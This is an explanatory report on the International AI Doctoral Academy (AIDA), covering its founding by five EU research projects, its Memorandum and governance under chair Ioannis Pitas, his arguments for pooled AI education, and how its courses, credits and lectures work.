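# Ioannis Pitas and the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA)

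## How EU research networks led to AIDA, and what its chair does

The International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA) is an alliance of universities, research institutes and companies that share PhD-level teaching in artificial intelligence. Members open courses and lectures to one another's doctoral students, who still earn their degrees from their home universities. Five EU-funded research projects founded AIDA, which opened officially on 3 November 2021. Its chair is Ioannis Pitas, a computer scientist in Thessaloniki, Greece, who edited the academy's first full plan.

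Pitas works on machine learning, autonomous systems and computer vision, the attempt to make computers interpret images and video. He earned his diploma and doctorate in electrical engineering at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, where he was professor of computer science from 1994 to 2025 and directed the Artificial Intelligence and Information Analysis Lab. According to Aristotle Forum's *Ioannis Pitas*, a biographical page, he is now a senior researcher at the university and at the Information Technologies Institute of CERTH, a Greek research centre. The page credits him with more than 980 papers and lists him as principal investigator on 47 research projects. He also coordinates TEMA, a project under Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that began in 2021. AIDA came out of the previous programme, Horizon 2020.

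### One call, five projects

The European Commission opened the ICT-48 funding call because it thought Europe had strong AI research centres whose efforts were scattered. *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, an entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, sets out the plan. The Commission would fund up to four networks of research centres, at about €12 million each, and one project of about €2 million to coordinate them. Every network had to include joint PhD programmes between universities and industry. The Commission wanted to create a "world-recognised brand" for industrially oriented doctorates in AI and to keep the graduates in Europe.

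By March 2020 it had picked the winners. Five consortia would share €50 million, as the university that was to lead the coordination announced in Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of “seed funding”* (2020). The four networks divided the field roughly as follows:

- AI4Media worked on AI for the media and for society.
- ELISE did fundamental research that started from machine learning.
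- HumanE-AI-Net studied systems meant to strengthen human intelligence rather than replace it.
- TAILOR worked on trustworthy AI.

The fifth project, VISION, had the job of coordinating the other four. Holger Hoos, a professor at Leiden, led VISION, which had eight partner organisations across Europe and a budget of just under €2 million, according to *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation of Networks*, a project sheet from CIIRC CTU, one of the partners.

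Since the Commission had put the same duty on each network, the natural outcome was four separate doctoral programmes, an awkward result for a call meant to reduce fragmentation. ELISE promised one programme for PhD students and another for postdocs, according to CORDIS's *Making Europe competitive in AI technology*. AI4Media, a consortium of 30 partners and 35 associate members, promised a PhD programme that would tie students to industry and give them a reason to stay in Europe, according to CORDIS's *AI technology for an ethical and trustworthy European media landscape*. The Commission had foreseen such duplication, at least in general terms, and had told the coordinating project to look for economies of scale in activities that the networks would otherwise run separately.

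### From a contractual duty to a joint academy

AI4Media began on 1 September 2020 as a four-year project coordinated by CERTH. One objective in its contract was to establish "a world-recognised PhD programme on AI", with targets of more than 25 doctoral students funded by the project, more than 30 funded from elsewhere, over 100 temporary stays at other institutions, four summer schools, and more than 30 new or improved courses. Work Package 9 was dedicated to this objective, and the Aristotle University was responsible for the first report on it.

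*IAIDA organisation and curriculum design* (Pitas, Koroni and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of how AIDA came about. It describes seven conference calls within AI4Media during the first six months and four more with representatives of the other projects. The participants first looked for similar tasks and objectives in the five projects. They then wrote down a minimum set of points on which most future members could agree, and turned this document into the memorandum of understanding that AIDA's members sign. AI4Media's academic partners saw the memorandum before the other projects did.

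VISION was the first of the other projects to adopt the plan, so Pitas and colleagues treat AIDA as a joint creation of AI4Media and VISION. HumanE-AI-Net and ELISE had also joined by the end of February 2021. TAILOR already had people on AIDA's committees but had not yet completed the formalities. The academy first used the acronym IAIDA, which remains in the report's title, and later changed it to AIDA, which Pitas and colleagues call "more artistically-inspired".

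Pitas's own contribution is clearest in the drafting of the report. He sent a first draft to his colleagues for contributions on 14 January 2021 and had a complete draft on 19 February. Alberto del Bimbo of the University of Florence then updated the curriculum, and AI4Media delivered the report on 27 February, a day before the deadline. These dates apply only to the report. Pitas and colleagues name no individual author for the Memorandum, which they present as the product of the talks between projects.

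They also marked one of the contractual targets, the establishment of a "PhD programme in AI for media", as fully met on the day they submitted the report. This was generous, since the Memorandum still awaited its final legal preparation and signatures, and students enrolled by exchanging emails with lecturers. More importantly, AIDA had become something different from what AI4Media had promised. It covered all of AI, not just AI for the media, and it left the doctorate itself entirely to the universities. AI4Media's partners had, however, started teaching a spring programme that month, with Pitas among the lecturers.

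AIDA could start operating once at least five founding universities had signed the Memorandum and at least one ICT-48 project had endorsed it. It officially launched on 3 November 2021 with 67 members and the participation of all four networks. In *International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA)*, an article for AI4Media's website later that month, Pitas (2021) placed the five projects under Horizon Europe, and the Swiss research institute Idiap repeated this in its launch notice, *AIDA*. Both are wrong, because the Commission ran the call and paid the grants under Horizon 2020.

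### Who founded it

Accounts of the founding differ slightly. In his article, Pitas wrote that the four networks and VISION founded AIDA "under the joint initiative of AI4Media and VISION". A few months later, AI4Media's *A successful launch of the International Doctoral Academy on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) described AIDA simply as the joint work of five projects, as did TAILOR when it reported its results on CORDIS. In its last report to the Commission, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, AI4Media listed the academy among its own achievements but added that it had established AIDA with the other four projects.

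VISION, the coordinating project, wrote much less about AIDA. Its last report, also titled CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, mentions AIDA once, as a working group that met occasionally. The report covers September 2023 to August 2024, long after the founding, so this brief mention is poor evidence that VISION played only a small part in 2020 and 2021.

None of these accounts credits Pitas personally with the founding. Idiap applied the word "coordinated" to him, while Pitas applied it to his university. Most plausibly, the Commission called for doctoral programmes, and the talks among the projects led to a joint form. Pitas's contribution was to turn one project's contractual duty into an organisation with rules, committees and a staff. Three of the four people on the support committee in February 2021 came from his university.

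### What the Memorandum set out to do

The Commission's influence extends to the wording. In the preamble to the Memorandum, the phrases about European strategic autonomy and about a "virtual laboratory" offering access to knowledge come almost word for word from the ICT-48 call. The four objectives are more specific to AIDA. In the version that Pitas and colleagues reproduce, they are:

1. to coordinate the members' education and training in AI for PhD students and postdocs, for instance by giving access to one another's courses;
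2. to become a world-level reference for AI education, and for AI research too;
3. to define mechanisms by which universities can share teaching assets for PhD-level AI;
4. to "envisage future efforts towards a charter" under which European universities would share, accredit and recognise PhD credits in AI.

The fourth objective is the most cautiously worded and would change the most. Members can work towards the first three voluntarily. A charter on recognition would commit universities in advance to counting courses taken elsewhere, and AIDA had no authority to require this. Under the Memorandum, any member may refuse to carry out a decision that conflicts with its national law or its internal rules, which for a university would include its rules on credits. When AI4Media's *AIDA* (2023) restated the objectives two years after the launch, it still described the fourth as "paving the way".

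### Members, assembly and board

The Memorandum distinguishes three main kinds of member, with different rights.

| Member type | Who can join | Seat in the General Assembly | Can give courses for credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Member | Universities with PhD studies in AI, in the EU or an associated country | Yes | Yes |
| Associate Member | Universities with PhD studies in AI in other countries | No | Yes |
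| Research & Industry Member | Research institutions and companies active in AI | No | No |

Founding Members are the universities from the ICT-48 projects that signed first, and they count as Full Members. Each Full Member sends one representative to the General Assembly, AIDA's highest body, which decides by a majority of those present. The assembly elects a five-member Management Board for a four-year term to run AIDA's operations and approve its yearly budget. Companies and research institutes have no vote in the assembly, despite the Commission's emphasis on industry, but they help elect the Research and Innovation Board, an advisory panel of outside experts.

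The assembly also elects a university as Coordinator. The Coordinator hosts AIDA's management and runs it mainly as one of its own funded projects, under its own procedures and national law. Students who want credit for AIDA activities register through the Coordinator. It issues their certificates of attendance, manages the website and mailing lists, and signs the Memorandum alongside each new member.

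Until the end of 2024, special provisions tied this structure to the grants. Only representatives of the ICT-48 projects could stand for the Management Board, AIDA had to help the projects meet their contractual duties in education, and the projects were to provide most of AIDA's resources. The provisions also named the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki as Coordinator for the first four-year term.

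### The chair

Under the Memorandum, the chair is the Management Board member who represents the Coordinator, so the assembly chooses the chair only indirectly, by choosing the coordinating university. The Memorandum itself named Thessaloniki as Coordinator for the first term, and Pitas was chair as the university's representative. University representatives must be professors with a record in AI, but they can be emeritus or retired, so the end of his professorship in 2025 did not in itself disqualify him. Aristotle Forum still lists him as chair.

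On paper the office is modest. The chair presides over the General Assembly, the Management Board and the Research and Innovation Board, and the Memorandum grants no power to decide anything alone. In their list of the Management Board, Pitas and colleagues even mark Pitas as "non-voting", and they do so again for the committees on curriculum, lectures, educational resources and dissemination. The four voting members of the board came from the other projects:

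- Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi of the University of Milan, for ELISE
- Mohamed Chetouani of Sorbonne University, for HumanE-AI-Net
- Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University, for TAILOR
- Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, for VISION

AI4Media, where AIDA began, therefore had a chair on the board but no vote. The paper gives no reason for this. The Memorandum's clause on the chair contains no such restriction and would not stop him from voting in the General Assembly on behalf of his university.

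All these rules come from a draft. In February 2021 Pitas and colleagues warned that AIDA's governing bodies might still adjust the Memorandum and the structure, and there are signs that practice did change. Idiap, a research institute, called itself a founding member at the launch, although the draft reserved that status for universities. By October 2024 AIDA had an Educational Planning Committee, which was not among the committees of 2021. It is uncertain whether Pitas later gained a vote on the board. The evidence that he represented Thessaloniki is stronger. After the launch both Pitas and AI4Media named the university as AIDA's coordinator, while Idiap named Pitas himself, as a professor there.

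Pitas's influence as chair probably comes less from votes than from having AIDA's office at his university and much of its business pass through him. In the *AICET2025 Lecture/Special Session/Tutorial/Short Course Proposal Form* (2024) for AIDA's summer symposium and school, the organisers asked for lecture and special session proposals to be sent directly to Pitas. Tutorial and short course proposals went to Stefano Berretti, who chaired the Educational Planning Committee, with a copy to Pitas. Pitas also supervises the moderation of AIDA's mailing list for its lecturers.

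## Pitas's case for pooling doctoral AI education in Europe

Pitas made his public case for AIDA in an article he wrote for AI4Media's website on 22 November 2021, nineteen days after the launch. In this short, promotional article, he makes four claims about what shared doctoral teaching could do for Europe, and he supports some much better than others.

### Four claims from 2021

Pitas's best-supported claim was that AIDA could reach a "critical mass", enough to have a large effect on university teaching, on the retraining of industry's workforce and on social problems such as disinformation. He assumed, without saying so, that a single university is too small to do this. Pooling would presumably help because a specialised course that attracts too few students at one university can fill up when fifty universities send theirs. He cited AIDA's membership of 50 universities and 17 research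 institutes and companies, 14 of which had joined in the previous three months. The total had not changed since the launch, so those 14 had apparently signed up before AIDA officially opened. Institutions were clearly keen to join, but these figures don't show whether they would teach much as members. Pitas also set no threshold for judging when AIDA had reached critical mass.

He also expected AIDA to attract talented researchers. The premise seems to be that researchers go where they can easily find knowledge and expertise, and that Europe has plenty of both but that both are scattered. A shared facility would give newcomers "an easy entry point to AI excellence in Europe". He gave no figures on applicants or arrivals, and even with AIDA, a student from abroad still has to win a doctoral place at a member university. Pitas wrote only about attracting people, whereas the Commission's aim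 in the ICT-48 call was to keep them. Keeping them is probably harder, since it depends on the jobs available after the doctorate.

His boldest claim was that AIDA can "ensure" European strategic autonomy in AI, meaning Europe's ability to act without depending on other powers for the technology. He argued that shared teaching would strengthen the research community, which would put Europe at the forefront of AI and so make it independent. He offered no evidence for any of these steps. The last is the weakest, because good research makes Europe independent only if someone in Europe turns it into systems that people use. Pitas made much the same point in 2025.

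Pitas's remaining claim is that AIDA can strengthen the link between AI and the humanities and help create a human-centred European kind of AI. His reason is that AIDA's coordinating university is named after Aristotle, who he says founded logic and ethics, both of which are at the core of AI. The university's name does not support the claim. Pooling could plausibly have this effect if philosophers and lawyers contributed courses and computer scientists took them, but the article contains no such plan. Pitas gives a better reason for the link in his later lecture slides, where he says that classical studies train critical thinking and precision and prepare students to deal with the ethical, legal and social implications of AI.

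### Citizen morphosis

Those slides belong to a much wider argument about education, in which doctoral students are a small part. Its central term is "citizen morphosis". *Morphosis* is Greek for education that forms a person, as opposed to training someone for a task. In *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article on artificial intelligence for a journal of the Greek Mathematical Society, Pitas (2025) draws this contrast when he argues that the aim should be to educate informed citizens and scientists, not just train users.

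Pitas holds that society and its surroundings grow exponentially more complex, and so do the data needed to describe them. Machine learning can automate the extraction of information from data, but people still have to produce knowledge and pass it on themselves. Judging by the number of research papers and Wikipedia articles, knowledge grows only linearly. If the gap keeps widening, he thinks, humanity as we know it could collapse. He cites as a precedent the failure to pass on Greek and Roman learning between the sixth and eighth centuries. He argues that, because the human brain has limited capacity, the remedy has to include better ways of teaching.

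The comparison of growth rates is weaker than it looks. Pitas concedes that knowledge has no commonly accepted, measurable definition, and the number of papers is a crude measure of it. But the practical concern does not depend on the exact growth rates. In his lecture slides, *AI University Education*, Pitas argues that a society in which one third of the population understands and benefits from scientific progress, while the other two thirds fall behind, poor and technophobic, is "simply not sustainable". He offers these fractions as a warning, without data. He concludes that AI education has to reach every level of schooling and every social class, and he mentions women, minorities and the Global South in particular.

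None of this leads directly to a doctoral academy. The closest link comes late in the 2025 article, where Pitas argues that the people who teach others need educating first, including schoolteachers, opinion-makers and those who decide on AI investments. There he presents AIDA as a provider of courses for future AI specialists and for scientists and students from other fields.

### Departments and compulsory courses

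Pitas wants every university with a critical mass of scientists to have a separate AI department. These departments would join informatics, mathematics, computer engineering and network science in new schools of "Information Science and Engineering". He compares this to the way physics and chemistry gave rise to electrical and mechanical engineering in the nineteenth century. At a minimum, he would add compulsory courses in mathematics, computing and AI to every degree.

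In the slides, Pitas proposes adding two or three compulsory courses in mathematics and computer science to each humanities subject. Students could also take a double degree, which he labels "X+AI", with a major in a humanities subject and a minor in AI that covers topics from linear algebra and probability to neural networks and language processing. Students of computing and electrical engineering would also have to study the ethical, legal and social implications of AI. Pitas admits that it may not be feasible to teach everyone mathematical and algorithmic thinking, because schools and universities have kept the sciences and humanities apart for so long.

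In *Undergraduate University AI Education*, a survey of bachelor's programmes, Pitas, Sotireli and two colleagues counted 64 universities outside China that offered undergraduate AI studies. China's education ministry had approved 440 programmes by 2022. Outside China, Europe accounted for 48% of the offerings and North America for only 15%. They argue that AI has outgrown computer science and should be its own discipline. Their own findings make this less convincing, because they suggest that a country can do very well in AI without separate bachelor's degrees. They rate AI education in the United States and Canada among the best in the world, although universities there mostly teach AI as a master's or doctoral specialisation.

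Pitas and colleagues based their model undergraduate curriculum, which has eight core subjects, on the curriculum AIDA had drawn up for PhD students. The idea of critical mass also connects the two levels, though Pitas does not make the connection. If only universities with enough AI scientists should open departments, the others need some way to borrow teaching.

However, he is wary of borrowing on a large scale. Virtual teachers could soon lecture to millions of students at once, and Pitas fears that a few big universities and global organisations will monopolise education as a few American companies monopolised online advertising. Most students would then learn remotely and cheaply, while those who could pay would learn in small classes and become the next elite. He is warning about education as a whole and does not apply this to AIDA. A pool of courses from dozens of universities could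 even work against such a monopoly, provided the teaching does not become concentrated in a handful of them.

### Technophobia and regulation

In spring 2023 an open letter by scientists and industrialists called for a six-month pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, voiced doubts about AI. Pitas replied on 8 May with a Euronews opinion article, *Artificial intelligence is not the new Tower of Babel* (Pitas, 2023), which he signed as AIDA's chair. He described some prominent scientists as sceptics about technology, "if not technophobic themselves". The article opens with a parable of a city whose masons build ever taller towers with the same methods, without understanding why they stand, while cracks appear.

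In his parable, Pitas accepts that his opponents' concerns are legitimate and that nobody knows why large language models work so well or whether they have a limit. But he opposes even a temporary halt to AI research, because he sees AI as humanity's answer to growing complexity and thinks a halt would risk a "catastrophic social implosion". This argument applies better to a general ban on AI research than to the letter, whose title, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, suggests a narrower target.

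Pitas came close to treating educated citizens as a stronger defence than regulation. He called AI and citizen morphosis together "our only hope" for a smooth transition to a knowledge society. The biggest current threat he saw was that AI systems could deceive large numbers of people with little education or little ability to check what they are told, and schooling is an obvious protection against that. But he wanted regulation as well, including international law that would require the registration of AI systems, and he wanted the systems to tell users that they were dealing with AI. He thought elected parliaments and governments, rather than companies or individual scientists, should have the first word on research with far-reaching social effects. He also wanted key AI technologies opened up, with compensation for the companies that would lose profits.

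In an interview with the Greek newspaper To Vima, he called safety a fundamental requirement and the American move away from regulating AI potentially dangerous. He welcomed the EU's AI Act but objected that its concept of risk is subjective, since a system that recommends job candidates counts as high-risk and one that recommends romantic partners does not. He predicted that the Act would collapse if the Commission lost even one court case over this.

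### Why Europe lags

The interview dates from 2025, on or after 11 February, because the interviewer asked about the EU's €200 billion for AI, which Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced that day. According to Proto Thema's *The EU aims to mobilize €200 billion in AI investments* (2025), investors and industry had promised €150 billion of that sum.

Pitas ranked Europe third in AI, behind the United States and China, and blamed European companies and policies. He told To Vima that European firms are less keen on innovation than American ones and that Europe generally lacks a culture of putting research results to use. He also argued that Europe protects personal data so closely that it fails to build a market on its own health records, while American companies profit from European data.

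Pitas does not include a shortage of PhDs in this diagnosis, and the publication record suggests he was right to leave it out. Heitor (2025), in *Europe and the need to Align, Act and Accelerate Research and Innovation*, reports that the EU produced 30% of the world's scientific publications on AI in 2021, compared with 28% for the United States and 42% for China. Europe had lost its lead to China but still published slightly more than the United States. If the problem is what happens to research after publication, better doctoral courses can make only a limited contribution to strategic autonomy, though they could still help if graduates brought new methods into companies.

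His call to attract scientists from abroad was about Greece. He said, without giving a source, that 11% of the world's top computer science researchers are Greek, and suggested using Pharos, an EU-backed computing centre in Greece, to attract some of them. But he doubted the plans for Pharos. He said such centres are expensive, use a lot of energy and become obsolete within about three years, and he had seen no specific plan for turning the computing power into products. "Most importantly, we need knowledge-intensive tools rather than capital-intensive ones," he said. He gave DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as an example of a cheap and clever strategy. Shared courses would fit this preference, since they mostly use lecturers whom universities already employ, though he did not mention AIDA in the interview.

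In his article for the mathematicians, Pitas wrote that returning scientists would be valuable as long as they were able and willing to propose solutions that suit Greece. AI tools for training firefighters in Boston, for example, differ from tools for educating Greek pupils.

### Pay, careers and the loss of researchers

A shared academy will attract researchers only if access to knowledge matters greatly to them when they choose where to work. Pappas (2025), a left-wing member of the European Parliament, however, blamed Europe's losses on low salaries, too few opportunities for cutting-edge research and cumbersome bureaucracy in a question to the Commission titled *Massive brain drain from EU universities is an existential threat*. He offered no data, and a parliamentary question serves a political purpose as much as a diagnostic one.

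A Commission report on AI talent in science is more useful because it draws on barriers that member states identified. *The AI Talent Equation*, a summary by SwissCore, Switzerland's research liaison office in Brussels, describes how researchers leave Europe, mostly for the United States, and leave universities for technology and finance companies. Those companies offer higher pay, better career prospects and data that academics cannot get. Universities add to the problem by judging researchers on publication counts and making it hard to return from industry. The proposed remedies include simpler visas, more flexible careers and more money for AI research.

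SwissCore reports that many European graduates in AI-related fields leave as early as their postgraduate studies, so a better doctorate at home could in principle influence their decision, even though shared doctoral courses cannot raise salaries or open up company data. The size of that influence is hard to know. The OECD's *Ensuring AI technologies work for people* charts the net movement of LinkedIn members with AI skills between countries from 2019 to 2024, but net flows don't show why people moved.

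Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese science minister, does see doctoral education as part of the answer. In a paper for a meeting of European doctoral schools in June 2025, he argued that it could help turn the brain drain to the United States into a gain if investment was adequate and an initiative called Choose Europe supported research careers. His argument, like those of Pappas and the Commission's report, is about European research as a whole and does not assess AIDA.

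### Courses for many or places for a few

ELISE, the machine-learning network among AIDA's founders, planned to compete for people more directly. According to CORDIS, its PhD and postdoc programmes were meant to attract "world-class talents" to Europe. The network could draw on 105 organisations and 202 core contributors, and its supporters held 60 European Research Council grants. These plans and resources do not show how many students came.

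The PhD programme of ELLIS, a European machine learning network, is a current example of the selective approach. The programme, which issued a call for applications for 2026, pairs outstanding students with leading researchers from universities and industry, and also offers training and networking.

This is probably the stronger tool for attracting an individual researcher. A good supervisor is a reason to move to a country, which an extra course rarely is, and a place with a salary also answers part of the complaint about pay. But only the students selected for a place benefit. Shared courses can reach students already at less prominent universities who would otherwise miss specialised teaching, although their usefulness depends partly on whether the home university counts the credits. The founders do not seem to have seen the two approaches as rivals, since ELISE joined AIDA while planning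 its own programmes.

### What EU plans have taken up

Pitas calls for AI to be taught in every discipline, including the humanities. This goes further than a similar proposal in the Commission's report on talent. According to SwissCore, the report recommends that universities make AI and machine learning an essential part of all scientific and technical fields, including PhD programmes.

The argument for pooling has since reappeared on a larger scale. On 8 October 2025 the European Commission adopted a strategy for AI in science, partly to deal with fragmented research resources, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science*. The strategy centres on RAISE, which the Commission designed as a virtual institute to pool computing power, data, talent and research funding from the EU, its member states and the private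 sector. The European Union's factsheet *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025) also lists the aim of attracting top talent "from Europe and beyond".

This is close to what Pitas wrote in 2021 about a common resource centre that attracts researchers. Brussels did not necessarily take the idea from him, since pooling was already an aim of the ICT-48 call before AIDA existed. RAISE also pools expensive resources that AIDA never had to share. National governments have supported similar measures. Bayern Innovativ's *Council of Europe*, which despite its title concerns the Council of the European Union, reports that ministers called for support for AI research networks and AI training for researchers. They also wanted a proposed European AI research council to make the best use of existing structures, which leaves room for academies like AIDA but does not promise them money.

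## How courses, credits and lectures are shared

AIDA relies on lecturers employed by other institutions, so a course usually involves two institutions. The host gives the course, and the sender is the member institution whose student takes it. The rules on credit apply to AIDA Students, who are registered PhD students and postdoctoral researchers at member institutions. The Management Board can admit others, such as master's students. Hosts can award ECTS credits, the European units of study load that let one university count work done at another.

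### From a proposal to a credit

Pitas and colleagues described most of the procedure in 2021, and AIDA added the details for lecturers in a call for courses in 2024. Together they give these steps:

1. A lecturer sends AIDA a proposal with the course's length, dates, fees and conditions for completing it. The host pays for organising and teaching the course.
2. An AIDA committee evaluates the proposal. AIDA lists the courses it accepts on its website and advertises them free of charge.
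3. A student asks to attend, and the student's supervisor confirms the request. The sender or the student pays the fee, if there is one, and any other costs of taking part.
4. The host lecturer deals with the paperwork at the host university and teaches the course. The host decides whether to award credits.
5. The lecturer notifies the Coordinator of each registration and each completion, successful or not. The Coordinator keeps the records as part of its own funded project.
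6. The sender decides, under its own rules, whether to count the credits.

Members don't have to pay AIDA for any of this unless they agree to. Membership does not guarantee free teaching, however. The lecturer and the host set the fee, and in the 2024 call AIDA suggested a 50% discount for AIDA Students or free places for a limited number of them.

AIDA mainly gives lecturers publicity. Its page for course organisers offers them a "seal of quality" and the use of its mailing lists. The page quotes D. Karatzas of CVC, a research centre, who reported that 120 of the 180 people registered for a course had come through the Aristotle University's lists. This is a single testimonial on a promotional page, but it supports Pitas's argument for critical mass.

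### What changed by 2025

In 2021 members supplied the courses, and the Memorandum obliged member universities to open some of their graduate teaching to AIDA Students on fair terms that the universities chose. By 2024 AIDA accepted proposals from any qualified professor, postdoc or senior researcher with a PhD, whether or not their university was a member. *Call for Fall 2025 / Winter 2026 AIDA course or seasonal school proposals* (Efi P, 2025) kept this policy and invited courses for AIDA Students or "other students worldwide".

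AIDA also changed its preferred course length to 5 to 16 hours, although it would still consider semester courses, web courses and seasonal schools. According to AI4AGRI, a project at a Romanian university, semester courses were open only to AIDA Students in October 2024.

AIDA seems to have moved from exchanging credits between universities towards finding audiences for short courses. In 2024 it asked lecturers to state the level, hours, fees, language and any exams, but not ECTS credits. The 2025 call did not mention credits, although hosts could still award them.

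AIDA has opened the programme to outside lecturers, although the Memorandum allows only member universities to host courses for credit. On its page for organisers, which is meant for outside lecturers as well as its own, AIDA promises AIDA Students that the courses will appear on their certificates. Either AIDA has relaxed the rule or a certificate can list courses that carry no credit.

### Formats and curricula

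The 2021 plan had three course formats. Semester courses took 40 to 70 hours and carried 5 to 7 ECTS credits. Short courses took 16 hours and carried 1.5 credits, and very short courses took 4 hours and carried 0.5. A student who took four very short courses would therefore earn 2 credits, half a credit more than for one short course of the same total length. Students who took a very short course as part of a longer one received only a letter of attendance for it.

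AI4Media's academic partners supplied the first courses, which Pitas and colleagues grouped into three curricula and a set of electives.

| Curriculum | Courses listed | ECTS credits listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI core | 12 | 43.5 | Introduction to Deep Learning; Statistical Learning in High Dimensions |
| AI and media | 15 | 40, with two courses undecided | Computer Vision Systems; Speech Recognition |
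| AI and society | 4 | 14 | Affective Computing; IP/IT Law and Emerging Technologies |
| Electives | 7 | 17.5 | Image Processing; Game Artificial Intelligence |

Some of the 38 courses on the list were only planned. The courses on speech recognition, natural language processing and human-robot interactivity had neither a host nor a lecturer. Two courses from research institutes, one on music and sound recognition and one on social media, carried no credits. The list also relied heavily on a few lecturers. Pitas was the lecturer for six of the 38 courses, and for three of the ten that AI4Media's partners scheduled for spring 2021.

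The Memorandum described a joint curriculum that might begin with four strands, one for each ICT-48 network, and something similar did emerge. *AI Education Taxonomy and AIDA* (2025), from the AI-on-Demand platform (AIoD), describes an AIDA curriculum split into core and specialised topics. AIoD is a European website for sharing AI datasets, models and teaching material. It has its own scheme for labelling teaching material, which it calls fully compatible with AIDA's curriculum. The scheme has seven core modules, from the foundations of AI to ethics and governance, and four specialised pillars that match the themes of the four networks. Material that lecturers upload to AIDA's site now also appears automatically in AIoD's library.

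### The certificate

AIDA Students who collect enough credits can receive a Certificate of Course Attendance from the Coordinator. Under the 2021 rule, a student chose one of the three curricula and needed S credits in total, including at least X from core courses in that curriculum and at least Y from core courses in the other two. Pitas and colleagues left the values of S, X and Y to the Management Board.

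They also gave two versions of the rule on electives. In the main text a student needs at least Z elective credits, but in the accompanying table a student may count at most Z. If the board had set X above 14, no student could have earned the AI and society certificate from the courses then on offer.

It is unclear whether the board ever set these numbers. AIDA still offers the certificate on its page for organisers, but neither that page nor the 2024 and 2025 calls for courses give a minimum. The 2021 formula would need rewriting anyway, because the curriculum has changed from three parallel strands to core and specialised topics.

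The certificate confirms which courses a student attended, but it is not a degree. Under the Memorandum, the student's own university remains responsible for the doctorate. Yet the executive summary of the same 2021 report describes AIDA as "offering multidisciplinary PhD degrees". The phrase probably repeats wording from AI4Media's contract. The Memorandum is the better guide because it is the document that members sign.

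### An example with three courses

Suppose that a doctoral student at a member university picks three courses from the 2021 list, each with a different host:

- Graph Neural Networks, at Université Côte d'Azur: 5 credits
- AI Ethics and Regulation, at KU Leuven: 5 credits
- Introduction to Reinforcement Learning, at the University of Florence: 1.5 credits

If the student passes all three and every host awards the listed credits, the student earns 11.5 credits. The student's own university may recognise all of them, only some (perhaps the 5 for ethics, if its doctoral rules require an ethics course) or none.

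Suppose a student seeking AIDA's certificate in AI core takes the courses on graph neural networks and reinforcement learning, which together give 6.5 credits in the chosen curriculum, and the ethics course, which gives 5 from another. The student would qualify if the certificate required no more than 6.5 credits from the chosen curriculum (X), 5 from other curricula (Y) and 11.5 in total (S). But the student has taken no electives, and so would not qualify if the board had adopted the version of the rule that made electives compulsory.

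Nobody could have taken this combination in 2021, because the list marked Graph Neural Networks as unavailable that year. Its lecturer, Marco Gori, gave a shorter introduction to the subject in February, but the programme listed no credits for it.

### Who bears the uncertainty

Voluntary recognition made AIDA easy to join. A university could sign the Memorandum without changing its doctoral regulations or agreeing to accept courses it had not examined. It could also open its courses on its own terms. If AIDA had required automatic recognition, many universities would probably have needed lengthy internal approval, and some would have stayed out.

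Students may spend a semester on a course that does not count towards their doctorate. The supervisor's confirmation does not remove this risk, because it covers the request to attend, not the credits. Students can ask their university beforehand whether it will recognise the credits, but the Memorandum does not oblige the university to commit itself. The proposed charter on credit recognition was meant to address this problem.

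An unrecognised course means extra work for doctoral students who must complete a fixed amount of coursework, but other students lose little as long as the course helps their research. AIDA's organisers knew that requirements varied, and their planning spreadsheet had a column for whether PhD courses were mandatory at each institution.

*Mapping of AI-oriented PhD programmes at TAILOR partners* shows how widely doctoral training varied across TAILOR, the network for trustworthy AI. For this survey, Sokol and Flach looked for structured training such as taught courses and recruitment in cohorts. They searched the partners' websites, asked the partners for corrections and emailed those whose information was still missing. Of the 54 partners, they excluded ten that were companies or non-educational institutions, and they found relevant training at the other 44.

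The contrasts are large:

- The Swiss university EPFL listed more than 40 courses for its doctoral programme in computer and communication sciences, while Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, listed five, mostly on language technology.
- Freiburg required its PhD students to take AI courses.
- Oxford had doctoral centres with set modules, one for autonomous systems and another for health data.
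- Trento offered technical courses alongside academic writing, brand development and one called "Theater teaches innovation".
- Italy was building a national doctorate from five federated programmes, each with its own field of application, such as health or industry.

Some of these differences may reflect how much each institution publishes in English, since Sokol and Flach read only English material. Even so, the survey helps explain why automatic recognition would have been difficult. A 5-credit course might replace a compulsory module at one university and have no obvious place in the doctorate at another.

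Sokol and Flach, who both sat on AIDA committees in 2021, proposed a different way of recording what students learn. They would arrange each area of AI as a tree of topics, starting with seven areas, including statistics, robotics and machine reasoning. A student would earn a badge for each stage along a branch and a special badge at its end. Each badge would state the minimum training it required, so universities could compare courses more easily and see what a student had covered as well as how many hours the course had taken. Universities would still have to decide whether to accept the badges. AIDA's later calls for courses mention only exams and other conditions for completion.

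### Lectures without enrolment

The AI Excellence Lecture Series is free and open to anyone, so it avoids the problem of credit. Well-known senior scientists alternate with promising younger researchers, whose talks AIDA calls "AI sprint" lectures. Each lecture lasts an hour, including about 15 minutes for questions. In 2021, AIDA posted each recording on YouTube right after the lecture.

Tinne Tuytelaars gave the first lecture, "Keep on learning without forgetting", on 26 January 2021. The title refers to the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Four weeks later, Pietro Perona spoke about measuring algorithmic bias in face analysis. Pitas and colleagues report an average audience of more than 250 for the first three lectures, though elsewhere they appear to give that figure as the total for the first two.

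The series was still running almost five years later, when Long Pham of University College Cork explained on 9 December 2025 how postgraduates could use AIoD's data, models and tools in their research (Efi P, 2025, *Live free 'AIDA AI Excellence e-Lecture' by Dr. Long Pham*). His lecture was closer to practical guidance than to a research talk. Enrique Alba of the University of Málaga now chairs the lecture committee, a post that Mohamed Chetouani held in 2021.

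AIDA also offers live and recorded web lectures. The first programme included a series by Pitas on 17 topics in computer vision and machine learning, and five video tutorials on subjects such as detecting anomalies in images. These formats cost little to extend to more students, but a recording alone is not evidence that anyone has learned the material.

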